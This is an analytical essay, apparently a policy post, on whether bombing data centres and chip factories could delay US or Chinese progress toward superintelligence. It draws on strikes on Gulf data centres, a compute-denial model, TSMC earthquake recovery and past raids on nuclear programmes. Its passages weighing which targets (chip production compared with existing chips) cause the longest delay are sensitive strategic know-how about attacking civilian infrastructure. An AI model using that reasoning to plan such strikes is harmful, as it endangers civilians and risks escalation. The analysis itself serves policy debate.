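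By September the project seemed to be in trouble. OpenAI had been expected to use a fifth of the campus but had not signed a lease (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*). But in November OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20–30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

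Construction never stopped. In December, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the first two buildings, with a combined 200 megawatts, were complete. They were about to enter testing while workers prepared the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. If the owners fill them with chips as efficient as those at OpenAI's site in Texas, the two buildings will hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat something like the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran had changed the Emirates' AI project, and probably its price, but had not prevented it.

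### A model of much larger attacks

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI?* (2026) models what would happen if an attacker destroyed a large part of either country's computing power. It starts from the "effective compute" a developer would need to reach a milestone, such as superintelligence or an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency.

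The model then combines a forecast of world chip production, an estimate of each country's share, and the AI Futures Project's model of how compute speeds up research on better methods. China has about 14% of the world's AI compute in this model, falling to 9% by the time of an attack as the United States stops China from getting around its export controls. An attack removes some of the country's chips, and the delay is the extra time the country then needs to reach the milestone.

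| What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|
| 50–90% of existing chips, once | Very little delay |
| Chip production | Up to nearly ten times as much delay if the attack comes early, but much less if it comes late |
| Existing chips and chip production | A similar maximum delay, but the attack stays effective for longer |
| Both, followed by 90% of all new chips every month | The longest delay |

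No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed its arrival by more than three years. As a rough guide, a state could expect a bombing campaign to delay superintelligence by one to five years, but not to stop it permanently.

Destroying chip production works best years before anyone has seen a dangerous AI, but few governments would risk a war over it that early. By the time the danger is obvious, the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs, and the attacker would have to hit several dozen sites on the rival's mainland. This would be extremely difficult for the United States and close to impossible for China, which would have more sites to destroy and has a military less able to fight far from home.

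The victim could also make better use of the chips that survive. In the model, a government can give nine-tenths of them to its leading developer, which stops serving customers and spends everything on research. Before the attack, this developer used 37% of its compute for customers. Suppose it had a fifth of the country's chips:

- Before the attack: 20% × 63% ≈ 13% of the country's chips work on its research.
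- After losing 90% of all chips, with pooling: 10% × 90% = 9% of the original number do.
- After losing half of all chips, with pooling: 50% × 90% = 45% do.

A country could therefore lose half its chips and still have a leading project more than three times as large as before. In the model, pooling chips nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and chip production. After an attack on production alone, pooling can leave the leading developer with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

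A government can pool its chips only once, so a country that has done so before an attack has nothing left to pool afterwards. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to pool its chips even without an attack, in clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one of its laboratories can keep up with the American ones. Pooling may also be harder than it is in the model, because the surviving chips would tend to be in smaller sites with different owners.

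### Why the loss of existing chips fades

Most of the chips a fast-growing country will have in two years don't exist yet, and an attacker can't destroy them today. Suppose a country's stock triples every year, close to the rate at which the largest sites have been growing. If it has one unit of chips now, it will have three after a year and nine after two. An attack that destroys 90% of today's stock removes 0.9 units. If building continues as planned, the setback is:

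- After one year: 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 units, and log(3 ÷ 2.1) ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.32 years, or about four months
- After two years: 9 − 0.9 = 8.1 units, and log(9 ÷ 8.1) ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.10 years, or about five weeks

The country is back to its original stock of chips in seven months. Until then it has a severe shortage, which could matter a great deal if a rival is about to overtake it.

The next table shows how much depends on continued building. It gives the setback, measured in the same way, for three cases.

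| Time since the attack | 90% of chips lost, building continues | 90% of chips lost, half as many new chips | No chips lost, no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 months | 11 months | 1 year |
| 2 years | 5 weeks | 9 months | 2 years |
| 3 years | 11 days | 8 months | 3 years |

In the model, attacks that stop the production of new chips have done about twenty times as much damage after two years as attacks that destroy nearly all existing chips.

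The middle column may be the most realistic for data centres. Private investors and insurers would probably hesitate to back new sites that might also be bombed. In the model, the government steps in and keeps building on schedule. The Emirates did keep building, but only a few data centres had been hit there, and the state supported the project. A country that had lost nine-tenths of its data centres might choose to spend its money on other things.

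Growth might also be slower. If the stock only doubles each year, the same attack leaves the country ten months behind after one year and more than four months behind after two. By slowing growth, the shortages of power and chips that already hold back AI companies would make an attack more damaging.

The three-year limit depends heavily on the model's assumption that AI will speed up its own improvement, so that better software methods soon make up for missing chips. If finding those methods requires large experiments, an attack would slow that research too, and the delay could exceed three years.

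The model also counts only the loss of compute. A war on this scale would disrupt electricity, trade and researchers' lives, which would add to the delay. But the model assumes that the attacker destroys its targets, and data centres may be harder to hit once their owners expect an attack. The exact figures are therefore very uncertain. The finding that the effect of a single attack on data centres fades quickly is more reliable, because it depends only on rapid growth in compute.

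### Chip factories

TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, so an attack on a few fabs could stop most of the world's supply. Earthquakes give some idea of how well the fabs recover from lesser disruption. After a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours, and it estimated its losses at about $92 million. A smaller earthquake in January 2025, closer to its southern fabs, cost it about $160 million. In 1999, an earthquake that killed about 2,400 people cut power to the fabs in Hsinchu, and most were operating close to normally within about two weeks.

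The fabs recovered quickly because their most important machines survived. A fire is a closer comparison with an attack. In March 2021, a fire at a Renesas car-chip factory in Naka, Japan, damaged about two dozen machines in part of one building. Renesas needed a month to restart production there and more than three months to return to full output, with help from its customers and suppliers.

If an attack destroyed a whole fab, TSMC would have to build another. Its first Arizona fab took more than three years to go from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024. TSMC builds faster in Taiwan, but it would have to wait for machines. ASML sold 44 EUV lithography machines in 2024. At that rate, replacing a hundred would take more than two years, even if nobody else bought any. Recovery would also depend on whether TSMC's engineers were alive and willing to return to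 work. In the meantime, TSMC's Arizona fabs and those of Samsung and Intel could make some AI chips.

Even three years without new chips would delay AI by less than three years, because developers would keep improving their methods on the chips they had. Suppose better methods triple effective compute each year and new chips would normally triple it again, for a ninefold gain. With no new chips, three years of better methods give a 27-fold gain, which would otherwise have taken a year and a half:

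log 27 ÷ log 9 = 1.5 years

The delay is therefore about 18 months, or only about a year if better methods give a tenfold gain each year. These figures again assume that a chip shortage doesn't slow research on methods, and they don't account for chips wearing out.

An attack on TSMC would hurt nearly everybody, since its fabs also supply the makers of phones, cars and medical equipment. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers lost production of 7.7 million vehicles in 2021 because of a chip shortage that was mild by comparison. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion and, in its first year, shrink China's economy by nearly 17% and America's by nearly 7%.

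China would also lose the Nvidia chips that its companies buy, smuggle or rent, and SMIC is far from able to replace them. The United States could attack Chinese fabs without losing its own AI chips, at least at first. But China could respond by attacking or blockading Taiwan, and American developers would then lose far more than Chinese developers had. Each country can therefore cut the other's chip supply, and this may protect the fabs better than air defences.

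### What bombing did to nuclear programmes

The Allies were already at war when they attacked the heavy-water plant at Vemork. Later attacks on nuclear programmes came closer to what a state might do to a rival's AI project. The best known is Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor in Iraq on 7 June 1981. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's study of Iraqi sources, found that the raid had mixed effects, though it had looked like a clear success for years. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors were monitoring it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein began a secret uranium enrichment programme. This was a slower route to a bomb, but the government was now much more determined to get one.

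The political scientist Dan Reiter reports that the Iraqi programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. By 1991 it was close to being able to build a bomb. Some of this growth might have happened without the raid, since Iraq was at war with Iran and had money from oil.

When the United States and its allies began bombing Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, the American target list included two nuclear sites. United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty, and they dismantled the programme over the following years. Bombers could destroy only what their governments already knew about, while inspectors could search buildings and question scientists. The inspectors had this access because Iraq had lost the war, and neither the United States nor China is likely to be in that position.

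Bombing doesn't always make a government more determined. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help, and Syria is not known to have tried again. Syria was poor and depended on foreign expertise, and a civil war began there four years later. The United States and China have far more experts and money than Iraq or Syria had, so they could start again much sooner.

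Iran's nuclear programme suffered heavier attacks in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its main enrichment plants. An early American intelligence report estimated the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. After the attacks Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA, so inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs after further enrichment. Eight months after the bombing, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

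A secret AI programme would be harder to run than Iraq's secret nuclear programme in one respect, because a frontier cluster needs as much power as a city. But model weights are much easier to hide than uranium. A government that lost its largest sites could keep its researchers and best models, and continue at smaller sites that satellites might miss.

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI?* also argues that time gained by bombing is worth less than time gained by agreement. The country under attack would probably move its AI work into protected sites under military control and look for AI capabilities that could defeat the attacker. Neither side would be well placed to study its models' safety or admit the other's inspectors. A two-year delay could therefore leave the world in more danger from AI than before, depending on how the two governments used it.

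### Civilian harm and escalation

International law protects a data centre that serves only civilians. If armed forces use it too, an attack may be lawful, but only if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. RUSI points out that an attacker can rarely weigh the two for a commercial cloud. Companies don't publish who uses which site, and they can move a customer's work to another country without outsiders noticing. Most governments don't know which data centres their own vital services depend on.

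A night strike on a remote site might kill very few people but still harm many. The losses in Bahrain included records that nobody will ever recover. An attacker that wanted only to stop training would also cut off the companies and public services that rely on the same chips.

A sane government might attack a nuclear-armed rival, and such attacks don't always lead to nuclear war. Ukraine has bombed Russian refineries and airfields for years. India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days in May 2025, then agreed to a ceasefire.

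An attack on dozens of American or Chinese sites would be much riskier. It would look like the start of a general war, and the victim would have minutes or hours to work out whether its nuclear forces were the next target. The victim might also believe that losing its AI projects meant losing its independence, the same belief that would have led the attacker to strike. A strike on one or two sites would be easier to present as a limited warning, but on the figures above it would delay very little.

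*Can the U.S. and China deny AI?* suggests that a third nuclear power with no AI industry of its own might also threaten both leading countries, in the hope of gaining time to negotiate. It would have no such industry to lose if they retaliated.

### Dispersal and hardening

Data centre owners have traditionally protected their sites with fences, cameras and guards, which are useless against missiles. According to Kahn, Chris McGuire, the former White House official who testified on export controls, told the *Guardian* that companies expanding in the Middle East might need missile defences. But interceptors can cost far more than the drones they shoot down, and a company can hardly operate them without the host country's armed forces.

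Underground sites are safer, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that they take three to five times as long to build. A government that buried its whole AI industry would therefore slow it down even if no one attacked. It would be more practical to bury a few important sites and spread the others out, as the United Arab Emirates seems to be planning.

Dispersal has become easier as developers have learned to train one model in several places. One successful attack on a run that uses a single site stops it until the developer finds other chips. If the run uses twelve equal sites and copes with failures, as Google's newer method does, losing one site removes about a twelfth of its compute, so an attacker has to hit many more sites to have the same effect.

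Dispersing or burying data centres also makes a treaty harder to enforce, because inspectors would have more places to visit and satellites can't see how many servers are inside a mountain. A threat to bomb data centres gives their owners a reason to build the sites that are hardest to monitor, unless the two sides have first agreed to keep data centres in the open.

Owners can also move the work to a safer country. When the drones hit, AWS advised its customers to switch to other regions, "ideally in Europe", and six months later most had left.
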